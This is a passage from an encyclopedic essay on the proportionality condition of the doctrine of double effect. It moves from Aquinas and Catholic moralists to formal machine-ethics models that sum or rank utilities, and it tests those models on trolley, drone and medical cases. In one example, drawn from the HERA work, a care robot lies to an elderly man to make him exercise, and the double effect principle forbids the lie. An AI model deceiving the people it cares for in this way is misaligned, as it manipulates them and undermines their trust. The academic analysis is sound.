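# The proportionality condition in formal models of double effect

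## Double effect and its proportionality condition

The doctrine of double effect is a principle of moral philosophy and Catholic moral theology about acts that do both good and harm. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One sets out to kill civilians in order to break the enemy's resolve. The other attacks a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. Even if both kill the same number of people, defenders of the doctrine condemn the first and allow the second.

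They allow the second only if the military gain is important enough to justify the deaths. This requirement is the proportionality condition. It can stay vague in ordinary moral argument, but a formal model of the doctrine, written as explicit rules from which a program can derive a verdict, needs a definite test.

### The four conditions

One of the standard wordings comes from the Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949). On his version, a person may perform an act that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold at the same time:

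1. The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is "a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect".

The third is the means condition and the fourth is the proportionality condition.

Connell's (1967) New Catholic Encyclopedia entry, *Double Effect, Principle of*, words the fourth condition differently. It requires the good effect to be desirable enough to "compensate for" the bad one that the agent allows. Mangan's clause is about a reason and Connell's is about an effect, and a reason can include things that are not effects, such as a duty or a right. Readers nonetheless usually take both wordings to mean that the benefit is large enough to offset the harm. Jean Pierre Gury, the nineteenth-century Jesuit with whom Mangan begins the doctrine's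 modern period, held that the reason is serious enough when no virtue, such as justice or charity, obliges the agent to hold back. He also required a more serious reason the more probable the harm was and the less right the agent had to do the act. Probability fits easily into a sum of goods and harms, but it is much less clear how a right to act would fit.

Later Catholic writers moved towards simply weighing the good effect against the harm. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer*, cites Gerald Kelly, who wrote in 1949 that the good effect must be important enough to "balance or outweigh" the harm. The Encyclopedia of Catholic Theology's *Principle of Double Effect* requires only that the bad effect not outweigh the good one. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry requires the good to outweigh the harm. When good and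 harm are equal, the first two wordings permit the act and the third forbids it.

Equal stakes can arise in realistic cases. In Connell's leading example, a pregnant woman will die of a cancerous womb unless a surgeon removes it, which will kill the fetus, so one life is weighed against another. Connell judges that her recovery compensates for the death, and he adds that the fetus would probably not survive even without the operation. This addition changes the comparison considerably, because the harm is then measured against what would have happened without the operation.

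Connell offers some guidance on weighing effects. An effect on society counts for more than an effect on one individual, a certain effect for more than a probable one, and a moral effect for more than a material one. He does not say how much more, or what to do when the guides conflict, as they would with a certain harm to one person and a probable benefit to society. In his wartime example, a nation fighting a just war may bomb an important military objective even if a "comparatively small number" of noncombatants die, but not if the number is out of proportion to the gain. He does not say what number would be out of proportion. Mangan would probably have accepted this imprecision, since he warned that the principle "is not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula" and admitted that moralists frequently reach opposite conclusions about identical cases.

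### Aquinas on self-defence

Most histories trace the doctrine to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and his discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologiae*, though some scholars doubt that he had the modern principle in mind. Aquinas observes that an act of self-defence can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker. He holds that a private person who intends only the first does nothing unlawful, unless the act is "out of proportion to the end" (English translation at aquinas.cc).

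Aquinas compares the force someone uses with the force that defence needs, though to a modern reader his condition sounds like a weighing of one life against another. Right after stating it, he explains that a man who uses "more than necessary violence" acts unlawfully, while one who repels force with moderation acts lawfully. If a push would stop the attacker, slashing him with a knife is out of proportion, whatever the two lives are worth.

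Mangan nevertheless reads the passage as stating his fourth condition. Kaczor thinks this conflates two kinds of proportion, since Aquinas compares a means with its end, while the later authors compare good effects with bad ones. On Aquinas's position, Kaczor argues, a lone defender may risk the lives of five attackers, or five hundred, to save his own, which no count of lives would permit. He adds that even if an innocent life counted for more than an attacker's, the right of defence under such a count would still weaken as the number of attackers grew, and would be weakest when the danger was greatest.

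Kaczor seems to have the better case on the text itself, since Aquinas defines his phrase where he uses it. Mangan can point to one further remark in the passage, that a person is bound to take more care of his own life than of another's. That remark compares what is at stake for two people, but it gives priority to one's own life rather than adding up what is at stake, and it would be hard to turn into such a sum.

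The tradition therefore uses one word for two ideas, weighing good against harm and limiting unnecessary harm. Philosophers call the second idea necessity. Connell separates the two. His second condition includes the rule that someone who can attain the good without the bad effect should do so, and his fourth condition covers the weighing. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* still repeats Aquinas's limit on violence in its teaching on self-defence.

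### The switch and the footbridge

Two runaway-vehicle cases help show which acts each condition rules out. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander, and the two cases now in general use follow her.

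In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. A bystander can turn a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man, and the only way to save the five is to push him into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. Many people accept turning the switch but reject pushing the man.

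| Condition | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good or indifferent in itself | Holds | Open to argument |
| The bystander's aim is good | Holds: to save the five | Holds: to save the five |
| The harm is not the means to the good | Holds: an empty side track would save the five just as well | Fails: without the man's body on the track the five die |
| The good is proportionate to the harm | Five lives against one | Five lives against one |

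The last row is the same in both columns, so the proportionality condition cannot explain why anyone would judge the cases differently, but the means condition can. The traditional doctrine absolutely forbids harm done as a means, while in the philosopher Warren Quinn's version such harm only requires more good to offset it.

A defender of the push might object that only the man's weight stops the trolley, and that his death is a side effect of using it. Foot had already ridiculed this kind of argument. She imagined explorers who dynamite a fat man stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave and then claim that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. Philosophers have not agreed on exactly what is wrong with the claim. Turning the switch is also disputed, and by 2008 Thomson herself had come to think that a bystander may not do it.

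Changing what is at stake in the switch case, while keeping its causal structure, isolates the fourth condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone swerves a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track with a workman on it. The workman's death does nothing to save the flower, just as the one person's death in the switch case does nothing to save the five. If the swerve is wrong, as nearly everyone will think, it is wrong because a flower is not worth a man's life, not because the swerve violates the means condition.

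Another variation of the trolley case illustrates necessity. The bystander at the switch also has a working brake that would stop the trolley before it reached anyone. Five lives still outweigh one, and the death is still a side effect, but turning the switch would now kill someone unnecessarily. A program that only compared the good and bad effects of turning the switch would still permit it.

### Why side effects still need a justification

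Under the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm can be wrong even if the agent did not intend it. Newcomers sometimes think the doctrine excuses any unintended harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a common misreading and answers with a medical example. In a familiar application of the doctrine, a doctor gives a dying patient morphine for severe pain, foreseeing that the dose will hasten death. (Specialists in palliative care report that opioids, used appropriately, rarely depress breathing, so the example is medically weak, though still useful philosophically.) Suppose instead that the patient has kidney stones and the dose is lethal. The doctor again aims to relieve pain, does not want the patient dead, and relieves the pain through the drug rather than through the death. If the first three conditions hold for the dying patient, they hold here too, yet the act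 is plainly wrong.

Necessity does not justify the lethal dose either. Suppose morphine is the only painkiller available and no smaller dose would relieve the pain. The doctor still may not give it, because the pain of kidney stones is not a grave enough reason for killing someone who would otherwise recover.

According to the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the dying patient's case is different because the patient is terminally ill, the need for relief is urgent, death is imminent, and the patient or a proxy consents. The entry also notes that consent does not naturally belong to a weighing of harms and benefits. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to reproduce the verdict from a list of effects alone, since the verdict depends partly on consent, which is not an effect.

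Foot makes the same point about side effects with merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous. The merchants do not intend the deaths, but in Foot's view they are still murderers, because earning a living is not the kind of end that could justify killing innocent people, whether intentionally or as a foreseen side effect.

### Terms for comparing goods and harms

The proposals to make the fourth condition exact rely on a few ideas from measurement theory and ethics. Three harms can illustrate these ideas: a headache, a broken leg and a death.

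An ordinal scale gives only the order of harms. Death, for example, is worse than a broken leg, which is worse than a headache. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this order as well as 1,000, 2 and 1 do, because the gaps between the numbers mean nothing.

On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps between harms are meaningful, so one can claim that the step from a broken leg to a death is fifty times the step from a headache to a broken leg. Calling one harm "twice as bad" as another also requires a non-arbitrary zero, which length has and temperature in degrees Celsius lacks.

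Aggregation means combining different people's gains and losses into one total or one verdict. Weighing five lives against one is the simplest kind. Someone who refuses to aggregate would compare the six people in the switch case one at a time and find that each stands to lose the same thing.

An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person's gain or loss is greater than another's, or equal to it. Ann can rank her own possible injuries and Ben can rank his, but it takes a further judgement to say whether Ann's broken leg is worse for her than Ben's headache is for him.

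Lexical priority works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If life has lexical priority over comfort, then saving one life comes before curing any number of headaches, and headaches matter only when the options save the same number of lives.

Under consequentialism, the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. Utilitarianism is the version that measures this goodness by total welfare. If the switch and footbridge cases both end with one person dead and five alive, and their outcomes don't otherwise differ, a consequentialist must judge them alike. A defender of double effect can treat them differently because of the means condition.

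### The programmer's problem

A programmer who has coded the first three conditions still needs a function for the fourth, which takes a description of an act and its effects and returns true or false. The cases leave open what that function should compute. In the switch case, counting lives seems to be enough, since five minus one is more than zero. The kidney stones case needs weights or a ranking, because pain relief and death have no common unit. When a defender faces five hundred attackers, a count of lives returns false, but Aquinas's test returns true as long as the defender uses no more force than he needs. In Connell's cancer case, the result may depend on whether a tie counts as a pass, or on whether to count the death of a fetus that would probably have died anyway.

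## The view that proportionality is a positive sum of utilities

Most programs that apply double effect use a net utility test for the fourth condition, proportionality. Someone gives each effect a utility, a number for how good (positive) or bad (negative) it is, and the program adds these numbers. The act passes if the total exceeds zero or, in one version, a fixed positive amount.

The claim that most formal models take this view is based on work by only a handful of research groups. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and listed three that applied double effect, from groups at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, the University of Freiburg and a university in Paris. The Rensselaer and Freiburg groups add up utilities, while the Paris group has compared numbers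 of people.

### Effects added up over time

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine as a list of clauses for a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from axioms. Their proportionality clause, in slightly simplified notation, is:

Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) for every f the act starts − Σ μ(f, y) for every f the act ends ] > γ

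The symbols mean the following:

- f is a fluent, a fact that can hold at one moment and not at another, such as "Ann has a headache".
- μ(f, y) is the utility of f at moment y, and can be any real number.
- t is the moment of the act, and H is the horizon, the last moment that counts.
- γ is a positive number that the total must exceed, which makes it a kind of margin.

The formula subtracts the utilities of the facts that the act ends, so ending something bad counts as a gain. Suppose Ann takes a pill at moment 0. It ends a headache with a utility of −2 per moment and starts nausea with a utility of −1 per moment. Each later moment contributes −1 − (−2) = 1, so the total is 3 if the horizon is 3 and 10 if it is 10. If γ is 5, taking the pill meets the proportionality condition only with the longer horizon.

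In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's trolley simulations, two people are on the main track. The agent can save them either by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person, or by pushing that person in front of it. A death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. Each moment should then contribute −1 − (−2) = 1, which is enough to exceed γ. This calculation requires counting the two averted deaths among the facts that the act ends, even though they never began. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran each simulation with and without the act, and comparing the runs would identify those deaths. They report that the switch and the push differ only on the means clause, so both acts meet the threshold and the push fails on the means clause.

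The clause on intention also comes with a remark about proportionality. The agent must intend at least one good effect, and the total should still exceed γ without the other good effects. Suppose a factory owner releases toxic smoke to save money, and the smoke happens to kill malarial mosquitoes. The lives saved might outweigh the harm in the full sum, but the stricter sum excludes them because the owner intended only to save money. This condition is stated in words but is not part of the formula, so a programmer who copied only the formula would omit it.

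Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, reuse the clause unchanged for an AI system that would decide when a gun may fire. In one simulation, the system permits a shot that kills a gunman and saves four police officers. If every life has the same utility, the clause allows this shot but would not allow killing five gunmen to save the same four officers, because the sum would be negative. Kaczor's complaint about counting lives in self-defence therefore applies here. A modeller could give the gunmen's lives a lower utility, but with enough gunmen the sum would still be negative.

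### Effects that depend on the act

The Freiburg work builds on Bentzen (2016), in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots*, who proposed a formal language of actions, causes, intentions and utilities. In this language, an act is permissible if a certain formula is true. Bentzen then started the HERA project (short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents) with Felix Lindner. HERA is a software library that judges an act by several ethical principles side by side, and Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, set out its definitions. The proportionality clause is:

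u(cons_a) > 0

Here a is the act, cons_a is the set of its direct consequences, and u adds up their utilities, which are whole numbers. Bentzen gives the same clause in his slides, *Formal Ethics for Social Robots* (2017). A consequence is "direct" in the technical sense used here if it would not have happened without the act, however long the chain of causes between them.

HERA's model of the switch case has two possible actions, a1 (throw the switch) and a2 (refrain), and two possible consequences, c1 (the one person dies) and c2 (the five die). Two equations describe the causes:

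- c1 := a1, so the one person dies if the bystander throws the switch.
- c2 := ¬a1, so the five die if the bystander does not. (The sign ¬ means "not".)

The utilities are proportional to the number of people. The one person's death has a utility of −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the five have a utility of −5 and their survival +5. The bystander intends to throw the switch and to prevent the five deaths.

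If the bystander throws the switch, c1 and ¬c2 hold, and the total is −1 + 5 = 4. If he refrains, it is 1 − 5 = −4. Lindner and colleagues calculate these totals for their utilitarian principle, which allows only the option with the highest total. The sum in the proportionality clause is also 4, which is positive, if the averted deaths count as a consequence of the act. Refraining has no direct consequences in this model, so they list double effect as not applicable to it in their table of verdicts.

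Limiting the sum to what depends on the act can change the total. In another of their cases, an overloaded boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest one into the sea. His death has a utility of −1 and the survival of the other three has a utility of +3. Since he would drown either way, his death is not a direct consequence of throwing him overboard, and the total is 3 rather than 2.

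The same rule would help the surgeon in Connell's cancer case. If each life has a utility of 1, the woman's recovery and the death of the fetus sum to 0, which fails the test. But if the fetus would have died anyway, its death is not counted, and the operation passes with a total of 1. Connell treated the fetus's prognosis as an additional consideration, whereas HERA's verdict depends on it entirely.

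### Everything true at the end

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended the approach from single acts to plans, which are sequences of acts. They wanted to judge a plan as a whole because a necessary early step may make things worse for a while. Their clause is:

u(s_n) > 0

Here s_n is the state of the world after the plan's n actions. A state is a complete list of facts, and its utility is the sum of the utilities of those facts.

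This sum has no time horizon, and it counts facts that the plan did not bring about. It also ignores anything that is over by the end of the plan. If a treatment causes a week of agony and the patient then recovers fully, the agony does not affect the total. A modeller who wants it to count must add a lasting fact, such as "the patient has suffered". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formula would count the agony for as long as it lasted, provided the modeller entered a utility for each moment of it.

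In the footbridge case, the man's death has a utility of −1 and the survival of the five has a utility of +5. The utilities after the push therefore sum to 4, as they do after the switch, so the push passes the proportionality clause. It fails the clause forbidding actions that are bad in themselves, because the modellers gave pushing a utility of −1. That value does not enter the sum, which covers only facts. The push also fails the means clause. To apply this clause, the program deletes the man's death from the effects of the push and runs the plan again. The trolley then kills the five, so his death was a means to saving them.

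This last result depends on how the modellers described the man. He is either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track", so deleting his death also takes his body off the track. If the model recorded his position and his death as separate facts, the program could delete the death and leave the body where it was, and the trolley would still stop. The push would then pass the means clause, and only the −1 for pushing would block it. Foot ridiculed this excuse in her example of the explorers.

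### Outweighing without a sum

Some formal versions require the good to outweigh the harm but do not sum utilities. The legal scholar John Mikhail put the doctrine partly into symbols in 2011. His version requires that the good effects outweigh the bad ones and that no morally better alternative be available, so it also includes a necessity condition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call his work one of the first careful treatments of the doctrine but do not consider it formal enough to automate.

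Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wrote a program that compares numbers of people. Their informal condition is that the good effect must be "at least equivalent" to the bad one. In the program, an act is impermissible if it causes both a good event and a bad event and the bad event involves more people. Similar rules cover events that the act prevents. Pulling the switch in the trolley problem passes because it kills one person and saves five, and it would fail if the numbers were reversed. A tie also passes, but it fails under both Freiburg sums.

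In the switch case the rule looks like subtraction, but it compares only one bad event with one good event at a time, which leads to strange results when an act has several effects. An act that saves five people and kills two others passes, because two is less than five. If the same act also saves one more person in a separate event, the program compares the two deaths with this single rescue and forbids the act, so saving an extra life makes it impermissible. The rule can also be too lenient, since an act that kills three people in each of two accidents passes if it saves five in a third place, even though six people die.

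Counting people also ignores what happens to them. Berreby and colleagues define a bad event as one that violates a right, and their examples of rights include property and safety. If the count treated every right the same, damaging two people's property would outweigh saving one person's life. However, they present the count as one of many possible measures, and a programmer could replace it without rewriting the rest of the model.

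### The case for adding up

Lindner and colleagues describe their proportionality clause, which requires a positive sum of utilities, as a weaker form of utilitarianism. But in a double effect program a positive sum is never enough to permit an act, because the act must also satisfy every other clause.

One of HERA's examples shows this. A care robot tries to get Mr Smith, an unmotivated elderly man, to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health has a utility of +5, so the lie totals 4, the same as throwing the switch. HERA's utilitarian principle permits both acts. Its double effect principle permits throwing the switch but forbids the lie, because the false belief is the means by which Mr Smith becomes healthy.

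Two acts with the same total utility can also differ in permissibility because the agents' intentions differ. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. The cars have the same utilities, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Hitting the dog is permissible only for the other car.

The net utility test is also less demanding than utilitarianism, since it requires only a positive total. If one plan totals 4 and another totals 6, a utilitarian must choose the second, while the test allows either. This fits the ordinary view that people may do something good without doing the best thing possible.

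The same leniency causes trouble when the better plan is also the less harmful one. If the bystander has a working brake as well as a switch, the Freiburg utilities give braking a total of 6, since all six people live, and turning the switch a total of 4. A utilitarian would insist on braking, but the net utility test permits turning the switch, and no other clause in either Freiburg model checks for a less harmful alternative. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a clause requiring that the act be unavoidable, which would probably rule out the switch, but they left it out of their working version because it needs a kind of reasoning that is hard to compute. A defender of the sum can fairly answer that necessity is a separate requirement, as it was for Connell, and needs its own clause, but the programs are still incomplete without one.

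In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), Bentzen recommends double effect for robots in disasters and military settings. For most civilian robots, he prefers a stricter rule, under which an act may not make anyone worse off.

Perhaps the best argument for the sum is that other people can inspect it, and those who disagree about it can at least find the number on which they differ. HERA reports which clauses an act satisfies and which it violates, and the project's robot, IMMANUEL, can turn the result into a spoken explanation. Someone who thinks the modellers undervalued honesty can change the −1 for Mr Smith's false belief. The lie satisfies the proportionality clause until that value reaches −5, when the total falls to 0.

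### How hard the test is to compute

Requiring enough good rather than the most good greatly changes how hard it is for a computer to check a finished plan. Lindner and colleagues proved the worst-case complexity of this check for each principle.

| Check | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| The utilities add up to more than zero | Polynomial time | The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem |
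| The plan satisfies every clause of double effect | co-NP-complete | Every violation has a short proof, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases |
| The plan satisfies the utilitarian principle | PSPACE-complete | The check needs a manageable amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially many steps |

The sum is easy to compute because the program only has to read the facts in the final state once. To check the utilitarian principle, the program must establish that no other plan could reach a better state, which may mean searching an enormous number of plans.

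Double effect falls in between because of the means clause. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a room in which someone has turned on a lamp and lit a candle so that an object becomes visible. If the program deletes the light from only one of them, the object is still visible. It has to delete both to show that the light was a means to seeing the object. The program may therefore have to try every combination of effects, and 30 effects have more than a billion combinations. The other clauses, including proportionality, take polynomial time to check.

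These results concern the worst case, and small examples run quickly. Each of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's trolley simulations took about a second. Adding a necessity clause would also probably remove part of the advantage over utilitarianism, since the program would then have to search for less harmful plans. Lindner and colleagues study a principle that requires a similar search, because it forbids any plan that ends in a harm another plan would have avoided. Checking this principle is PSPACE-complete, as is checking the utilitarian one.

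### Where the numbers come from

The sum is easy to compute partly because the program is given the utilities. The obvious objection is that choosing them is the hard part of judging proportionality, and none of these models includes a method for doing it. In a footnote, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that a system might learn its utilities, note that this can be very hard, and then assume that a utility function already exists. Lindner and colleagues also treat the utilities as an input, and leave it to the modeller to make them consistent if consistency is wanted.

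The natural reply is that the modeller is supposed to provide the values. Logic is useful for working out what follows from premises, even though it cannot establish which premises are true. In the same way, a double effect program can show what follows from a set of values without justifying them. This division of labour is reasonable, and it seems harmless in the switch case, where every person stands to lose the same thing and multiplying all the utilities by ten would not change the sign of the total.

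The modeller still has to decide what counts as zero. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assign −1 to a death and 0 to everything else, including survival. With those values in the Freiburg planning model, the state after throwing the switch contains one death and five survivors, for a total of −1, so the program classifies the rescue as impermissible. A utilitarian would favour the rescue on either set of numbers, because one death is better than five. Comparing two options requires only the difference between their totals, but testing whether a single total is positive requires a non-arbitrary zero.

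HERA includes one method for learning values. In an example Lindner and colleagues borrow from earlier work, a robot is uncertain whether it should bake a cake for people or kill three of them. It starts with four equally likely combinations of cakes being good or bad and deaths being good or bad. It updates the probabilities after observing someone praise a cake, and again after observing someone condemn a death. Under double effect, the probability it assigns to baking being permissible rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability for killing falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

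The robot learns from this only whether each thing is good or bad. In all four possibilities, the three deaths have a value of 3 or −3 and the cake has a value of 1 or −1. The modellers chose those sizes, and praise or blame cannot change them. Proportionality depends on the sizes, so the method does not answer the main question.

In the kidney stones case, the program forbids the lethal dose if the modeller assigns −1,000 to the patient's death and +10 to the relief of pain, but permits it if he changes the value of the death to −5. Any sensible modeller will choose something like the first pair of numbers, but only because he already knows that the dose is wrong, so the program reproduces his judgement without helping him to make it.

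When people are unsure of the verdict, they have nothing to check the utilities against. Connell's example of bombing a military objective is such a case, because he never said how many noncombatant deaths would be too many. If a modeller gives the objective a utility of 50 and each death −1, the program will permit the bombing at 49 deaths and forbid it at 50. This limit is much more precise than Connell's rule, but it comes entirely from the modeller's choice of 50. If the modeller chose 500 instead, the program would permit the bombing at 499 deaths.

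## The view that ranking effects is enough

If nobody can say whether a military objective is worth 50 deaths or 500, a modeller may prefer to leave out such numbers and only rank effects by how much they matter. People who cannot agree on how many bruises equal a death can still agree that a death is worse than a bruise. A proportionality test that uses only such rankings is an ordinal test.

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) propose a test of this kind in *Embedded ethics*, which models how an autonomous machine could judge its options under several moral theories, including double effect. Some dilemmas set human lives against things of a different kind, such as strategic goods. They consider the two hardly comparable, even if the lives are counted and the goods priced, so a purely numerical order does not help. They also criticise Berreby and colleagues for basing proportionality only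 on the number of lives saved.

### Ranking one effect against another

Their version of double effect keeps the conditions on the act, on means and on proportionality. They omit the condition on intention and assume that the machine never wishes for a bad effect.

The proportionality condition starts from a relation between single effects. In slightly simplified notation, f ≲ g means that f is proportional to g, and it holds when the importance of f is lower than or close to the importance of g. Importance depends on the context and on the agent, and the modeller enters the rankings by hand. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the relation has two properties:

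- It is reflexive, so every effect is proportional to itself. In the first version of the model, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (2016), they explain that the closest match for a slap is another slap.
- It is transitive, so if f ≲ g and g ≲ h, then f ≲ h. If a lie is proportional to a theft and a theft to a murder, a lie is proportional to a murder.

The proportionality relation can hold in only one direction. Striking someone who is trying to kill you is proportional, but trying to kill someone who has struck you is not. The relation holds in both directions when two effects are about equally important.

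An act therefore meets the condition when its good and harm are equal, as it does for Berreby and colleagues. The words "close to" also allow a harm slightly graver than the good. Even the Encyclopedia of Catholic Theology's wording, under which the harm must not outweigh the good, would forbid that.

### Two rules for sets of effects

Most acts have several effects, so the model also needs a rule for comparing sets. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two, which they adapted from earlier work on reasoning with preferences. If F is the set of bad effects and G the set of good ones, then F is proportional to G under each rule when:

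- **EachForOne:** for every f in F there is some g in G such that f ≲ g. Every harm must be proportional to some good.
- **OneForEach:** for every g in G there is some f in F such that f ≲ g. Every good must have some harm proportional to it.

A program applies EachForOne by going through the harms and looking for a good important enough for each. It applies OneForEach by going through the goods and looking for a harm minor enough for each.

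Bonnemains and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sam, who wants a candy. If he steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. He finds the guilt acceptable for a candy, but not the punishment. The theft fails EachForOne because the punishment is not proportional to any good. It satisfies OneForEach because the candy is the only good and the guilt is proportional to it. If Sam buys the candy, he loses his money but the seller also gives him a lollipop, and the purchase satisfies both rules.

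Sam could also kill the seller, but he would then go to jail and never have candy again. Both rules reject the killing because neither harm is proportional to a candy. Oddly, the seller's death is not among the harms, because an effect counts as bad in this model if it is undesirable for the agent, and the example covers only what Sam would suffer. The killing would still fail the first condition, because Bonnemains and colleagues classify killing as a bad decision.

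In the switch case, the two rules give the same result. The model treats the five people as a single item, so each option has one good effect and one bad effect. The modellers assume that one death is proportional to saving five people, and that five deaths are not proportional to saving one. Turning the switch therefore passes, and doing nothing, which the model also counts as a decision, fails.

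In the footbridge case, the bystander has no acceptable option. Pushing the man passes the proportionality condition but fails the other two, while doing nothing passes those two but fails proportionality. HERA avoids this result because it does not apply double effect to refraining.

### The drone dilemma

Bonnemains and colleagues designed a wartime case in which the choice of rule changes the verdict. An enemy missile launcher is going to target an allied ammunition factory of great strategic value, and an allied drone is on its way to destroy the launcher. Before the drone arrives, a missile is launched at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can go on to destroy the launcher, in which case the missile hits the shed and harms the civilians.

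The modellers classify both decisions as good in themselves. They then assume four rankings:

- The destruction of the drone ≲ the safety of the civilians.
- Failure to reach the goal ≲ the safety of the civilians.
- The threat to the factory ≲ the safety of the civilians.
- Harm to the civilians ≲ the safety of the factory.

They also take it that harm to the civilians is not proportional to keeping the drone undamaged.

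| | Interpose itself | Pursue goal |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects | Civilians safe | Drone undamaged, goal reached, factory undamaged |
| Bad effects | Drone destroyed, goal not reached, factory threatened | Civilians harmed |
| Means condition | Fails: the drone's destruction is what saves the civilians | Holds |
| Proportionality under EachForOne | Holds: each loss is proportional to the civilians' safety | Holds: the harm is proportional to the factory's safety |
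| Proportionality under OneForEach | Holds: the drone's destruction is proportional to the only good | Fails: no harm is proportional to keeping the drone undamaged |
| Verdict | Unacceptable | Acceptable under EachForOne, unacceptable under OneForEach |

EachForOne permits the drone to let the missile harm the civilians. OneForEach forbids this, and since the drone may not shield them either, both of its options are unacceptable. Bonnemains and colleagues report both results without choosing between the rules. They are more troubled by the first column, and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

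The verdict under EachForOne depends on the fourth ranking. The modellers rank anything human above any goods when they apply utilitarianism to the same case. Under that ranking, the harm to the civilians can be proportional to the factory's safety only if the harm is "close to" that safety in importance, so the verdict probably depends on what "close to" means.

### Testing the two rules

Bonnemains and colleagues point out that the choice of rule can change the result, but they do not test the rules on cases where the right answer is obvious. The cases below are not theirs, but use the same definitions and the modellers' assumption that all human lives are equal.

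Suppose a lorry driver swerves to avoid one pedestrian, knowing that his tanker will burst and the gas will kill a thousand people in the next street. Their deaths are not a means to saving the pedestrian. If each death is a separate effect, each is proportional to the life he saves, because one life is as important as another. EachForOne therefore permits the swerve. It allows a good that has already justified one harm to justify another, so one good can justify any number of harms.

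OneForEach has a different fault, which is that adding a trivial harm can make a killing permissible. In the kidney stones case, the lethal injection fails because the patient's death is not proportional to the relief of his pain. But if the needle also leaves a small bruise, the injection passes, because the bruise is proportional to the relief of pain, which is the only good effect.

The modellers' own examples have the same fault. If Sam felt no guilt, he would face only the punishment, and his theft would fail OneForEach. In one version of the footbridge case, Bonnemains and colleagues list a second harm, that the person who pushes becomes a murderer, and assume that this is not proportional to saving the five. The push still passes OneForEach because the man's death is also listed, but it would fail if the second harm were the only one listed.

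Under OneForEach, an extra benefit can also make an act impermissible. Turning the switch would be impermissible if it also cured someone's headache, because the only harm is a death, and a death is not proportional to curing a headache. The drone's attack on the launcher is impermissible for a similar reason, since the drone comes back undamaged. Suppose the enemy shoots the drone down on the way home, and losing it matters no more than completing its mission. The loss of the drone is then proportional to reaching the goal, the harm to the civilians is proportional to the safety of the factory, and no other goods remain. OneForEach now permits the attack, although the outcome is worse by one drone.

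In the 2016 paper, Bonnemains and colleagues also allow a modeller to apply both rules together. Applying both would block the lethal injection, because the death still fails EachForOne. It would not block the lorry driver, because each of the thousand deaths is proportional to the life he saves, and that life is the only good. It would still forbid a bystander to turn the switch if doing so also cured a headache.

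### One fact or five

The lorry driver's swerve passes only if the modeller enters the thousand deaths as separate effects. If he enters them as a single effect, "a thousand people die", the swerve fails, because a thousand deaths together matter far more than one life. Likewise, both rules permit a bystander to turn the trolley away from one person and towards five if the modeller enters the five deaths as separate facts, but forbid it if he enters them as one.

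Bonnemains and colleagues say that a fact concerns an item, which can be one living being or several, so their definition does not determine which description is correct. They put the five people on the track into one fact, which gives the right answer in the switch case but is not a general policy.

A modeller could adopt a general policy of one fact per person, but then the lorry driver would be permitted to kill the thousand. He could instead combine all the harms into one fact and all the goods into another. The two rules would then always give the same result, but neither would assess proportionality, because the modeller would have to decide for himself whether the combined harm was proportional to the combined good and enter the answer.

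### How small steps add up

The relation between single effects also needs repair. It is transitive, and it treats an effect as proportional to anything close to it in importance. In a long series of injuries from a bruise to death, each can be so slightly worse than the one before that the two are close in importance. Every injury is then proportional to its milder neighbour. By transitivity, death is proportional to a bruise, and someone could justify a killing by the bruise it prevents.

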